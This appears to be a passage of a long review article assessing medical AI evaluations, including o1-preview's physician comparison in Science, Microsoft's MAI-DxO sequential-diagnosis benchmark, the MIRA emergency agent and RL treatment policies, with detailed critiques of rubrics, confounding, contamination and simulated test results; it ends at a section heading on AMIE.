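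In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) come closest to using outcomes to choose treatments with a language model. They decided against training the language model directly on survival because of the credit assignment problem and because outcomes are missing for treatments that doctors didn't choose.

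The language model only learns to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. A separate numerical model, the critic, learns from whether patients survived or died to estimate how good each combination is. For each decision, the system draws eight suggestions from the language model. It discards those on which the critic's two estimates disagree too much, unless that would discard all eight, and then picks the remaining suggestion that the critic rates highest.

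This limits how far the system can depart from what doctors do. If the language model suggests the critic's top-rated combination 10% of the time, the chance that it appears among eight suggestions is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. For a combination suggested 1% of the time, the chance is 8%. The critic can therefore make unusual treatments more common, but it can't make the system regularly choose one that doctors almost never use.

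Pei and colleagues used the records of 500 other patients to estimate the value of the system's choices and the doctors' choices, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. The estimates were 0.881 for the system and 0.667 for the doctors. This improvement is too large to be believable. About 15% of these patients died, and with hospital stays of the usual length, a value of 0.881 would mean that only about 2% died. Without the disagreement check, the estimate for the system was 1.022, above the maximum possible value. At a second hospital, the estimated gain was 0.058, with a confidence interval that included zero. Pei and colleagues say that the estimates rest on a small effective sample size, that unrecorded factors may have affected them, and that they are not evidence of lower mortality.

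Staying close to doctors' choices does not remove confounding, because the critic still learns from patients whose doctors chose treatments according to how ill they were. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how much confounding can matter, using numerical RL and the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The usual reward is based on disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee instead predicted each patient's disability from their condition on arrival and used the difference between the predicted and actual disability as the reward.

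For example, a severely ill patient with a predicted score of 4 might end up at 3, and a mildly ill patient with a predicted score of 1 might end up at 2. The usual reward is higher for the second patient's treatment (−0.33 against −0.50), although that patient did worse than predicted. In Rhee's version, the first patient's treatment gets +0.17 and the second's gets −0.17.

With the usual reward and an added penalty for early deterioration, the learned policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0101, a small but highly significant difference (*p* = 0.0002). After Rhee adjusted both parts of the reward for the patient's initial condition, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant. The adjustment may remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, and it can't correct for differences between patients that the registry didn't record. Rhee therefore recommends it as a stress test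 for claims of improvement, not as a way to prove that a treatment works.

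## o1-preview compared with physicians in Science, April 2026

The most prominent claim that a language model reasons better than doctors concerns o1-preview, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The claim doesn't rest on a clinical reward. That December, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) reported in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* that the model outdid physicians at diagnosis and at planning care. They later added an experiment on emergency patients, and the title no longer included "superhuman" when *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) still write in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* that the model outperformed physicians in every experiment, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

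OpenAI has said it trained the o1 models with large-scale RL to reason at length before answering. It has not published the tasks, the rewards or the training data. The tasks may have included medical questions, but no public information suggests that OpenAI used simulated patients or physicians' rubrics like those used for ResidencyRL and Baichuan-M3.

### Five tests on written cases

Five of the six experiments used written cases, and the physicians' scores came from earlier studies of the same cases.

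The first experiment used case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, difficult cases that researchers have used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. o1-preview read 143 of them and wrote a differential diagnosis for each. Two attending physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5, with 5 for a list that contained the published diagnosis. The model's list included it in 78.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 70.7% to 84.8%), and its first choice was right in 52% (44% to 61%). The model did better than physicians on 101 cases that they had also attempted. It also chose the right next test in 87.5% of the 136 cases where choosing one made sense.

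The second experiment tested how well the model explained its reasoning in 20 teaching cases, each with four stages. It used a ten-point scale for the reasoning in a doctor's notes. o1-preview got full marks for 78 of 80 notes, attending physicians for 28 of 80 and residents for 16 of 72. Counting only perfect notes makes the gap look larger than it was, because the median score in the earlier study that supplied the baseline was 9 out of 10 for attendings and 8 for residents (HealthDay News, 2024). The researchers also checked whether the model's first list of diagnoses for each patient included the dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss. It typically included 92% of them, not significantly more than the physicians did.

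Two more experiments used cases from randomised trials of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The trials compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only ordinary resources such as medical websites. The table gives median scores, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

| | o1-preview | GPT-4 alone | Physicians with GPT-4 | Physicians without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management, 5 cases | 89% (79–91) | 42% (33–52) | 41% (31–54) | 34% (23–48) |
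| Diagnosis, 6 cases | 97% (95–100) | 92% (82–97) | 76% (66–87) | 74% (63–84) |

The management cases tested decisions about what to do next for a patient. The model scored 89% on them and physicians without AI scored 34%, which is the study's most quoted result. After adjusting for differences between cases, the model's lead was 48.4 points (95% confidence interval 38.3 to 58.5). On the diagnostic cases, which have never been publicly released, its lead was 20.2 points, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9. Six cases with one answer to each were too few to establish whether the model was better at diagnosis.

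The last set of written cases asked for probabilities, such as how likely a patient is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. A panel had worked out reference ranges from the medical literature, and 553 residents, attendings, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had already given their estimates. The preprint lists the median answers after a positive test:

| | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
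|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 94.9% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 2–11% | 10.9% | 68.7% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

o1-preview was far closer than the clinicians on two of the four conditions. It shared their mistake on pneumonia and made a worse one on urinary tract infection. A doctor who relied on that estimate might well prescribe an antibiotic the patient didn't need.

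### Seventy-six emergency patients

The emergency experiment tested o1, the full version of the model, on the records of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers randomly picked 80 patients admitted from the emergency room over two weeks, and the published results cover 76 of them. The model and two attending physicians in internal medicine read the same text from each patient's record and listed possible diagnoses at three stages of the patient's care. The first was triage, when the record contained little more than the complaint, the vital signs and a nurse's note. The second was after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and the third was at admission to a ward or intensive care.

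An answer counted as correct if one of its top five diagnoses was exactly right or very close. The percentages are from *Science*, and the intervals in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated here from the 76 cases.

| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (56–77) | 55.3% (44–66) | 50.0% (39–61) |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% (61–81) | 61.8% (51–72) | 52.6% (42–63) |
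| Admission | 81.6% (71–89) | 78.9% (69–87) | 69.7% (59–79) |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, and the two physicians 42 and 38. The confidence intervals overlap, but all three read the same cases, so comparing them case by case is a more sensitive test than checking for overlap. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission.

The gap narrowed mainly for Physician 1, from 12 points at triage to 3 at admission. Physician 2 was 17 points behind at triage, 20 after the emergency doctor's assessment and 12 at admission. According to the preprint, the later records included the treating doctors' own reasoning, and the admission record included their assessment and plan. This probably explains part of the narrowing, because by then the model and both physicians could read what a doctor who had examined the patient thought was wrong.

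Two other attending physicians, who were also study authors, decided the correct diagnosis. Each read the patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and they settled disagreements in person. The same two then graded the lists. To hide who had written each one, software reduced every answer to a ranked list of up to five diagnoses and spelled out abbreviations. When asked whether a person or a model had written each list, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of them and the other for 94%.

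Hiding the source protects against favouritism, but not against wrong diagnoses in the records used for the answer key. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time before discussing their differences (kappa 0.51).

The choice of patients may matter more. Everyone in the sample was ill enough to be admitted, but a triage nurse also sees people who will go home the same day. A model that overdiagnoses serious disease would do well on the admitted patients but alarm many of the others. The experiment can't detect this, for the same reason that studying only biopsied patients gives misleading results about a screening test.

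This is nevertheless the study's best evidence. The patients were real, and nobody had tidied up their records for teaching. The records were private, so the model is very unlikely to have memorised them. The model and the physicians had the same information and the same graders. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, said in an interview for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) that the results show the models' diagnostic performance isn't just an artefact of written test cases. He also said that deploying a model wouldn't necessarily improve care.

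### How a long list earns points

In May 2026 Lim published a letter about the study, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. Lim mainly criticizes the comparison of 89% with 34%. The scoring for the management cases adds points for each suitable item and almost never subtracts any. In one question about a patient losing weight, 22 items can earn points, and a CT scan of the abdomen is worth as much as asking whether the patient can afford food.

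*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that produced the physicians' scores and includes one of the five cases in full. A 72-year-old woman has had emergency gallbladder surgery. Four days later, she has two hours of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. The question is whether to start a full-dose blood thinner, and what factors matter. The table shows how two invented answers score on the trial's rubric.

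| | Points available | Right decision, brief reason | Wrong decision, long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the blood thinner | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The patient's preference | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A standard stroke-risk score | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Up to three of five other factors, such as bleeding risk | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 7 |

The answer with the wrong decision scores 78%, and the one with the right decision scores 44%. The long answer could also name ten irrelevant factors without losing points.

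The supplement to Goh and colleagues also prints two physicians' answers to the whole case. The lower-scoring physician got 8 of 23 points, or 35%, close to the 34% median for physicians without AI. That physician ordered a heart ultrasound, held off on the blood thinner because of the recent surgery, and arranged a heart monitor and a visit to a cardiologist. The rubric counts the decision to wait as wrong, even though the researchers had picked these cases to study decisions with no clear right answer. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues warn that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail, so the median doesn't mean that physicians handle two-thirds of such decisions badly.

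A similar problem affects the case conferences. In one, the patient had a skin infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix*. o1-preview listed anthrax as the most likely diagnosis, tularaemia second and *Erysipelothrix* third. It got the full 5 points, the same score it would have got for listing *Erysipelothrix* first. In another case, for a patient with Crohn's disease, the model suggested more than 30 tests, including a possible bone marrow biopsy. The graders rated the plan helpful, one step below the top mark.

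### Replies to the scoring objection

Brodeur and colleagues wrote in the preprint that o1-preview tends to be wordy and that this may have raised its scores. This caveat is no longer in the limitations section of the *Science* paper.

Goh and colleagues defend their rubric by arguing that many clinical exams also reward good answers without penalising bad ones. They limited the points for each question so that adding to a list would eventually stop raising the score. They found that, among the physicians in the trial, an answer scored about 0.3 points more for every 100 extra characters. Adjusting for length cut the benefit of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7.

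At that rate, o1-preview would have needed some 16,000 extra characters per case, about 2,500 words, to gain 48 points. The rate may not hold for a model's answers, but it suggests that length doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 scored only 42% on the same rubric, so being a language model wasn't enough to earn a high score. Its published answer to the heart rhythm case left open whether to start the blood thinner. o1-preview probably made better plans than GPT-4, but the total score doesn't show how many of its extra points came from better decisions.

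Lim also argues that the model's lead is large where lists earn points and small where the test requires focused judgement, but the pattern is weaker than that. Lim sees little or no advantage on the unreleased diagnostic cases, but the model led by 20 points there with a wide interval, which makes its advantage uncertain rather than small. In the emergency experiment, nobody could get credit for more than five diagnoses, and o1 still led at triage. A physician who named only two would have been at some disadvantage in that experiment, but much less than on the management cases.

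An easy check would be to have the new graders score the earlier answers from physicians and GPT-4, mixed with o1-preview's and in the same format. Clinicians could then mark unnecessary or harmful suggestions as well as good ones.

### Physicians who used GPT-4

In the management trial, physicians using GPT-4 scored a median of 41%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, thinks the doctors may have been deferring to the model without realising it. That is possible, but similar scores don't show that the doctors gave the same answers as the model.

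The diagnostic trial suggests the opposite. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the physicians had copied the model's answers, they would have done much better. Perhaps they wrote poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested neither explanation.

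Brodeur and colleagues didn't have any physicians use o1-preview. The model's score of 89% therefore doesn't measure how well a doctor would score with its help, and the two GPT-4 trials suggest that one can't predict this from the model's score alone.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of judgement should give the model and the physicians the same task and the same reasons to be thorough. In the management trial, physicians had one hour for up to five cases and received $100 or $200 for taking part. Those without AI spent an average of 11.5 minutes on each case and had no particular reason to write down everything they thought of. Physicians who spent more time scored higher, by about 0.6 points per minute. A model can produce a long answer quickly, which is a real advantage but not the same as better judgement.

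The same people should also grade both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them. Only the emergency experiment did this. In the other experiments that needed graders, the graders scored only the model's answers, and the researchers compared the results with scores from earlier studies. Lim's summary is right that different graders had scored the physicians' answers, but wrong that the physicians had worked on different cases. On the management cases, the graders within each group agreed well with one another, but that doesn't show that the two groups were equally strict.

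Only two physicians took part in the emergency experiment. The study as a whole included "hundreds of physicians", but 553 of its participants only estimated probabilities. After the emergency doctor's assessment, the two physicians' scores differed by 9 points, nearly as much as o1's differed from the better physician's. With a different pair, o1's lead could have been much larger or have disappeared. Both physicians in the experiment were internists, whose training suits the admission stage better than triage. A comparison with a dozen emergency physicians would show where the model falls in the normal range of doctors.

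The model and the physicians all worked from text alone, which removed much of what a doctor would normally use, such as how ill the patient looks. The model also did not have to collect the information, whereas Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to request it step by step. As ResidencyRL's results on CRAFT-MD showed, a test that supplies all the findings may overstate a model's ability. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, objected to the press release's statement that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The model's task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues agree that emergency decisions often concern how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

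Finally, a fair test requires that the model hasn't already seen the answers. OpenAI's main training data for o1-preview ended in October 2023, and many of the case conferences were published before then. The model found the diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. But those percentages imply that only 34 cases came after the cutoff. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a drop of about 23 points to a rise of about 10, so the comparison can't rule out a substantial benefit from memorised cases. The private emergency records are much better evidence that the model can diagnose patients it has never read about.

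### Why Rao and colleagues found weak differential diagnosis

Two weeks before the *Science* paper, a study from Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital group, appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including o1, on 29 published teaching cases. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about the differential diagnosis (the list of possible diagnoses), tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. They did best on the final diagnosis but often failed more than 80% of the questions on the differential. Rao and colleagues concluded that models settle on one answer too early.

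The two studies scored differential diagnoses differently. Suppose an answer key lists four conditions that a doctor should consider, and the patient has one of them, a clot in the lung. A model lists the clot, two of the other three conditions and one incorrect condition. Brodeur and colleagues would give this answer full marks because it includes the true diagnosis. Rao and colleagues would count it as a failure because they gave full credit only when an answer included every correct option and no incorrect ones.

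All-or-nothing scoring produces high failure rates even for fairly accurate models. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently, it will get at least one wrong and fail the question 80% of the time. The models tested had average accuracies of 81% to 90% across all the questions, and they were only about 8 points less accurate on differential diagnosis than on choosing tests. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, says that every model failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. That makes the lists sound mostly useless, though many may have contained only one mistake.

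The failure rate also doesn't show what kind of mistake the models made. A model could fail by leaving out conditions it should have considered, as it would if it settled on a diagnosis too early, or by listing too many. Rao and colleagues would need to count these two kinds of failure separately to show that premature closure was the problem.

They also introduced a combined score meant to reward balance across five domains. The score is the area of a five-sided plot of a model's accuracy in each domain, as a share of the largest possible area. But a model with 90% in every domain scores 0.81, and one with 100% in four domains and 50% in the fifth scores 0.80, so the score barely penalises a serious weakness in one domain.

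The researchers may also have lowered the scores by leaving reasoning off in models where it could be switched on or off, although the models designed for reasoning still did better than the rest. But the cases are public, so some models may have seen the answers. Medical students graded the responses, one student per response. No physicians took the test, and Rao and colleagues say that it wasn't designed to compare models with people. Doctors might also fail most of the differential questions under the same rule, so the study neither supports nor refutes a claim of superhuman diagnosis.

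It does test whether a model can leave out diagnoses that don't belong, which Brodeur and colleagues' scoring mostly doesn't measure. This matters because each unnecessary suspicion can lead to another scan or biopsy. A fair test of differential diagnosis would give credit for the true diagnosis and for other dangerous possibilities, subtract points for implausible ones, and give doctors the same questions.

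### Which sense of "superhuman"

The data support the claim of superhuman performance on several written tasks, if "superhuman" means scoring higher than the physicians who took the same test. The most convincing result is for suggesting diagnoses from a short emergency record, where o1 beat two attending physicians under mostly fair conditions. This ability is especially useful for catching a possibility that a busy doctor has overlooked. Rodman told Narang that its most obvious use is spotting errors before they happen.

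The study doesn't show that o1-preview is superhuman in the sense that chess programs are, able to do what no human can. The better of the two published physician answers to the heart rhythm case scored 21 of 23 points, or 91%, slightly above o1-preview's median across the five management cases. Attending physicians also wrote 28 perfect notes. A thorough doctor can evidently match the model on at least some of these tasks, and the study didn't compare it with the best diagnosticians.

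The data also don't show that patients would be better off with the model making the decisions, which is the sense of "superhuman" that matters most to them. No patient received care based on its advice, and the scoring rarely counted the harm a bad suggestion could do. Newer models would probably score higher on the same cases, but higher scores wouldn't show that patients would benefit. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials with real patients, and a later clinic study of Google's AMIE, which shares a lead author with theirs, is a first step toward such trials.

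## Microsoft's MAI-DxO compared with physicians in Science, October 2026

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) starts with a few sentences about the patient and, unlike o1-preview, has to ask for everything else. In results published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, it diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for general practitioners and internists. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the test and an earlier version of the system.

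### Paying for each finding

The test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), takes its 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences, which Brodeur and colleagues also used. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and who hasn't improved on antibiotics. On each turn, the doctor or model can ask questions, order tests or end the case by committing to a diagnosis.

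A language model called the gatekeeper answers the requests. It has the whole case file, including the final diagnosis, but is instructed to release only what the question or test would have shown in practice. It turns down vague requests and doesn't interpret results. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

A second model, OpenAI's o3, scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 counts as correct, which means the main disease is right and any omission would leave treatment largely unchanged. Adding an unrelated diagnosis lowers the score to 3, so listing many diagnoses can't earn points as it could in the o1-preview study. The best 2025 version of MAI-DxO also ran on o3, which could have biased the scores in MAI-DxO's favour. But physicians who graded 112 of the same diagnoses disagreed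 with o3 on only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

The test also estimates what each diagnosis would cost. An uninterrupted series of questions counts as one $300 doctor's visit, and medical tests are priced from a large American health system's 2023 list. Suppose a blood test costs $100 and an MRI scan $1,500. A doctor who asks five questions, orders the blood test, asks two more questions and orders the scan runs up a bill of $300 + $100 + $300 + $1,500, or $2,200. Extra questions during either visit would add nothing to the bill, whereas Murphy and Saenz's simulator charged for every question.

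### One model playing five doctors

MAI-DxO instructs a single model, without retraining it, to play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then agrees on its next step.

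MAI-DxO has several versions. One estimates the cost of each order and lets the panel cancel tests. The most accurate version in 2025 ran several panels independently and had another panel choose the final diagnosis.

One example from Nori and colleagues is a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital in its first round and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test supported this. The total cost was $795.

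### The October results

The *Science* study added 325 emergency cases. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the main scores. The intervals are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated for this report from the number of cases.

| | MAI-DxO | Generalists with references |
|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | 83.2% (79–87) | 36.1% |
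| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% (76–84) | 46.8% |

The same calculation wouldn't work for the doctors, because their answers aren't independent. In the 2025 preprint, for example, 21 doctors produced 764 diagnoses of only 56 cases. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, all in the United States or Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%.

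The biggest change since the preprint is what the doctors could look up. Nori and colleagues had barred search engines, language models and other online medical information, partly because the original cases are on the internet. In the new study, generalists without references scored about 22%, according to PSM's *ШІ Microsoft перевершив лікарів у тестах на діагностику*, a Ukrainian report. Doctors with references scored 36.1%, so references seem to add about 14 points. The system's advantage fell from about four times the doctors' accuracy in the preprint to 2.3 times. PSM reports that the doctors with references could also use the internet. If some of them found the published case, 36.1% would overstate their diagnostic ability.

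The researchers also asked the doctors in the preprint to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Hurrying probably lowered their accuracy somewhat, but it can hardly explain a gap this large.

The cost claim is harder to interpret. IBTimes UK reports that MAI-DxO's tests cost a third to a half as much as the doctors'. But with GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, MAI-DxO spent roughly $5,400 on each journal case. At that ratio, the doctors would have spent $10,800 to $16,200 per case, compared with $2,963 in the preprint. The saving may come from a cheaper version of the system or from the emergency cases, or the prices may have changed. PSM mentions a version with a tighter budget that was 81% accurate, so the 83.2% result and the largest saving may not have come from the same setting.

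### What the panel adds to the model

Microsoft also ran the underlying models without the panel, using a short prompt. The o3 figures below come from the preprint, the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash figures from UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, and the GPT-5.5 figures from Inc. Russia.

| Model and cases | Alone | With the panel | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
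| o3, journal | 78.6% | 81.9% | $7,850 alone, $4,735 with the panel |
| GPT-5, journal | 78.9% | about 83% | $8,400 alone, about $5,400 with the panel |
| GPT-5.5, journal | 72% | nearly 87% | slightly lower with the panel |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, journal | 46.4% | nearly 69% | not given |
| GPT-5.5, emergency | about 85% | about 85% | similar |

With GPT-5, the panel mainly reduced the cost of testing. GPT-5 alone scored 43 points higher than the doctors who had references, and the panel added about four more. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained far more from the panel but still scored about ten points below GPT-5 alone, so the choice of model mattered more than the panel.

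GPT-5.5 is the exception, gaining about 15 points. It is newer than GPT-5 but did worse alone, which suggests that the short prompt suited it badly. In the preprint, that prompt did little more than tell the model to ask enough questions, order tests and then give a diagnosis. A better comparison would use one detailed prompt telling the model to track several diagnoses, look for contrary evidence and watch the cost. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the model benefits from playing five doctors or just from clearer instructions.

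On emergency cases, the panel made no significant difference to accuracy or cost. According to Inc. Russia, Microsoft says that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible accuracy, and that the system is meant to improve accuracy and cost together. The first point is plausible, but the second doesn't explain the result, since cost didn't improve either.

### Generalists on specialists' cases

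The journal publishes these cases because they are difficult and instructive. A general practitioner would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues give the example of sending a complex cancer to an oncologist. They call it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of cases. No specialists took part in the October comparison, so the result can't show that MAI-DxO is better than the doctors who would usually make these diagnoses.

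The study does show that one system can cover many specialties in which a generalist working alone does badly. This could be valuable where the nearest specialist is hours away. For a large hospital, the relevant comparison is with a generalist who can call a colleague. Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should compete with hospital teams instead of individuals.

Some of this could be tested with existing data. About 14 doctors diagnosed each of the 56 cases in the preprint, so the researchers could check how often the most common diagnosis was right. That would be a fairer comparison for the version of MAI-DxO that pools several panels. Testing specialists would require new data, because each case would have to go to someone in the right field who hadn't already read it.

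### Tests the patient never had

A case file contains only the results of tests that somebody ordered. At first, the gatekeeper returned "Not Available" for any other test. Nori and colleagues found that this revealed which lines of inquiry the real doctors hadn't followed and discouraged reasonable alternatives. They changed the gatekeeper so that it returns an invented result consistent with the rest of the case, without labeling it as invented.

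These invented results can affect which diagnosis MAI-DxO pursues. The preprint includes a transcript of the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart and major blood vessels. MAI-DxO first ordered a blood test for IgG4-related disease, an inflammatory condition, and the gatekeeper invented a normal result. MAI-DxO then switched to testing for Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in tissue, and ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays. The gatekeeper invented those results too, and both closely matched Erdheim-Chester disease.

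The gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, so the results it invents will tend to support the right answer and count against the wrong ones. Real results are more often misleading, since a biopsy needle can miss the diseased tissue and a healthy patient can have an abnormal blood test. Doctors and models used the same gatekeeper, but whoever orders more unusual tests will benefit more. DiagGym also works from the recorded diagnosis and has a similar weakness.

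AIDOC, an AI agent, works through simulated emergency visits inside a hospital record system, which instead returned "N/A" for tests the patient hadn't had. In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, a referee criticised this as unrealistic and suggested having a clinician play the record system and supply the missing results. "N/A" can also be a clue. If the agent asks for a scan for a clot in the lung and gets "N/A", the treating doctors probably saw no strong reason to look for one.

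Each method therefore has its own bias, and old records can't supply the true results. Microsoft could at least measure how much the synthetic findings affect MAI-DxO's accuracy, because the transcript in the preprint labels each finding as real or synthetic. If accuracy were much lower in cases where the decisive finding was real, the overall score would be too high.

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) published the AIDOC study in *Nature* as *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. They renamed the system MIRA because a radiology company was already called Aidoc. The first version of the study compared the system with four residents and two specialists, and the referees objected that this group didn't represent the doctors who usually handle emergencies. The researchers added four board-certified physicians, who diagnosed 78.1% of 311 cases correctly, compared with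 87.8% for MIRA.

### Emergency records as an answer key

Microsoft's emergency cases suit generalists better than the journal cases do. They come from *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), a database of about 425,000 emergency stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. MIRA's cases come from the same hospital, but MIRA led board-certified physicians by about 10 points, while MAI-DxO led generalists by about 33. The tasks differ a good deal, since all of MIRA's patients had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. Even so, the contrast shows how much an AI system's lead can depend on the choice of cases and doctors.

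According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), Microsoft's full set has 488 cases, 163 of which were reserved for development. It includes only patients who were admitted to hospital and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and it leaves out those who went straight to intensive care. Like the o1-preview study, it excludes the many people whom an emergency department sends home.

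The recorded diagnoses are a more serious problem. Clinicians reviewed 71 of them and corrected 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed diagnoses are wrong as often, a system that was always right would score only about 82%, unless many of the errors were small enough for the judge to overlook. This partly supports Microsoft's argument about a maximum score, but makes a score of 85% harder to interpret, because a model might reach it partly by reproducing the hospital's mistakes. If the gatekeeper sees the recorded diagnosis, as it does in the journal cases, the results it invents would help the model do this.

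### Cases the models may have read

The journal's cases are behind a paywall, but models may still have trained on them. To check for this, Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, hidden until they had finished designing MAI-DxO. With o3, the system got 83.9% of these right, compared with 81.9% of all 304, so there is no sign that it relied on memory of older cases. But with only 56 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 91%, so the check could have missed a moderate effect of memorization. Most but not all of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

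That check doesn't apply to newer models. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so its training data could include every case in the set. Its low score without the panel, though, suggests it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

The emergency records are too old for their dates to rule out that a model trained on them. Researchers need approval to use the records, so they are less likely than ordinary web pages to be in training data. But one of MIRA's referees wanted readers warned that its model, GPT-4o, might have trained on records from this database. The same warning applies to Microsoft's emergency results.

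### "Medical superintelligence" and the hospital test

Microsoft announced the 2025 results in a post called *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said then that having several agents debate a case is "what's going to drive us closer to medical superintelligence" (heise online, *On the way to medical superintelligence*). He described the October results as another step towards it, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*. The October data support the narrower claim that general models have become very good at diagnosing difficult written cases, and that debate between agents usually adds less than the choice of model.

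Microsoft has also said that the system needs testing on more common problems. Nori and colleagues point out that none of the journal patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that isn't there. The cost estimates also leave out some harms of unnecessary tests, including discomfort, delay and the risks of invasive procedures.

The next step is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied the emergency records. Patients will receive standard care, and those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. Suleyman expects major deployments in 2027, according to bdnews24's *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026).

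Real patients will give vaguer answers than the gatekeeper, and some will turn out to have nothing serious, so this should be a much better test of diagnosis. It can't show whether patients do better when doctors follow the system's advice, because that advice won't affect their treatment. The problem of missing results will also return, because if MAI-DxO recommends a scan that the doctors don't order, nobody will know what it would have shown.

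## Medical AI with real patients: AMIE and AI Consult in clinics

MAI-DxO and o1-preview worked only from written cases and records. Google's AMIE and AI Consult, a tool from the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, have been used with patients who were seeking care, with clinicians in charge throughout. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 and AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The developers guided these general models with detailed instructions instead of retraining them, so neither tool's use in clinics tests training with clinical rewards. ResidencyRL's trained model has not had a comparable test with patients, and Liévin and colleagues say it needs one.

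### AMIE before the doctor's visit

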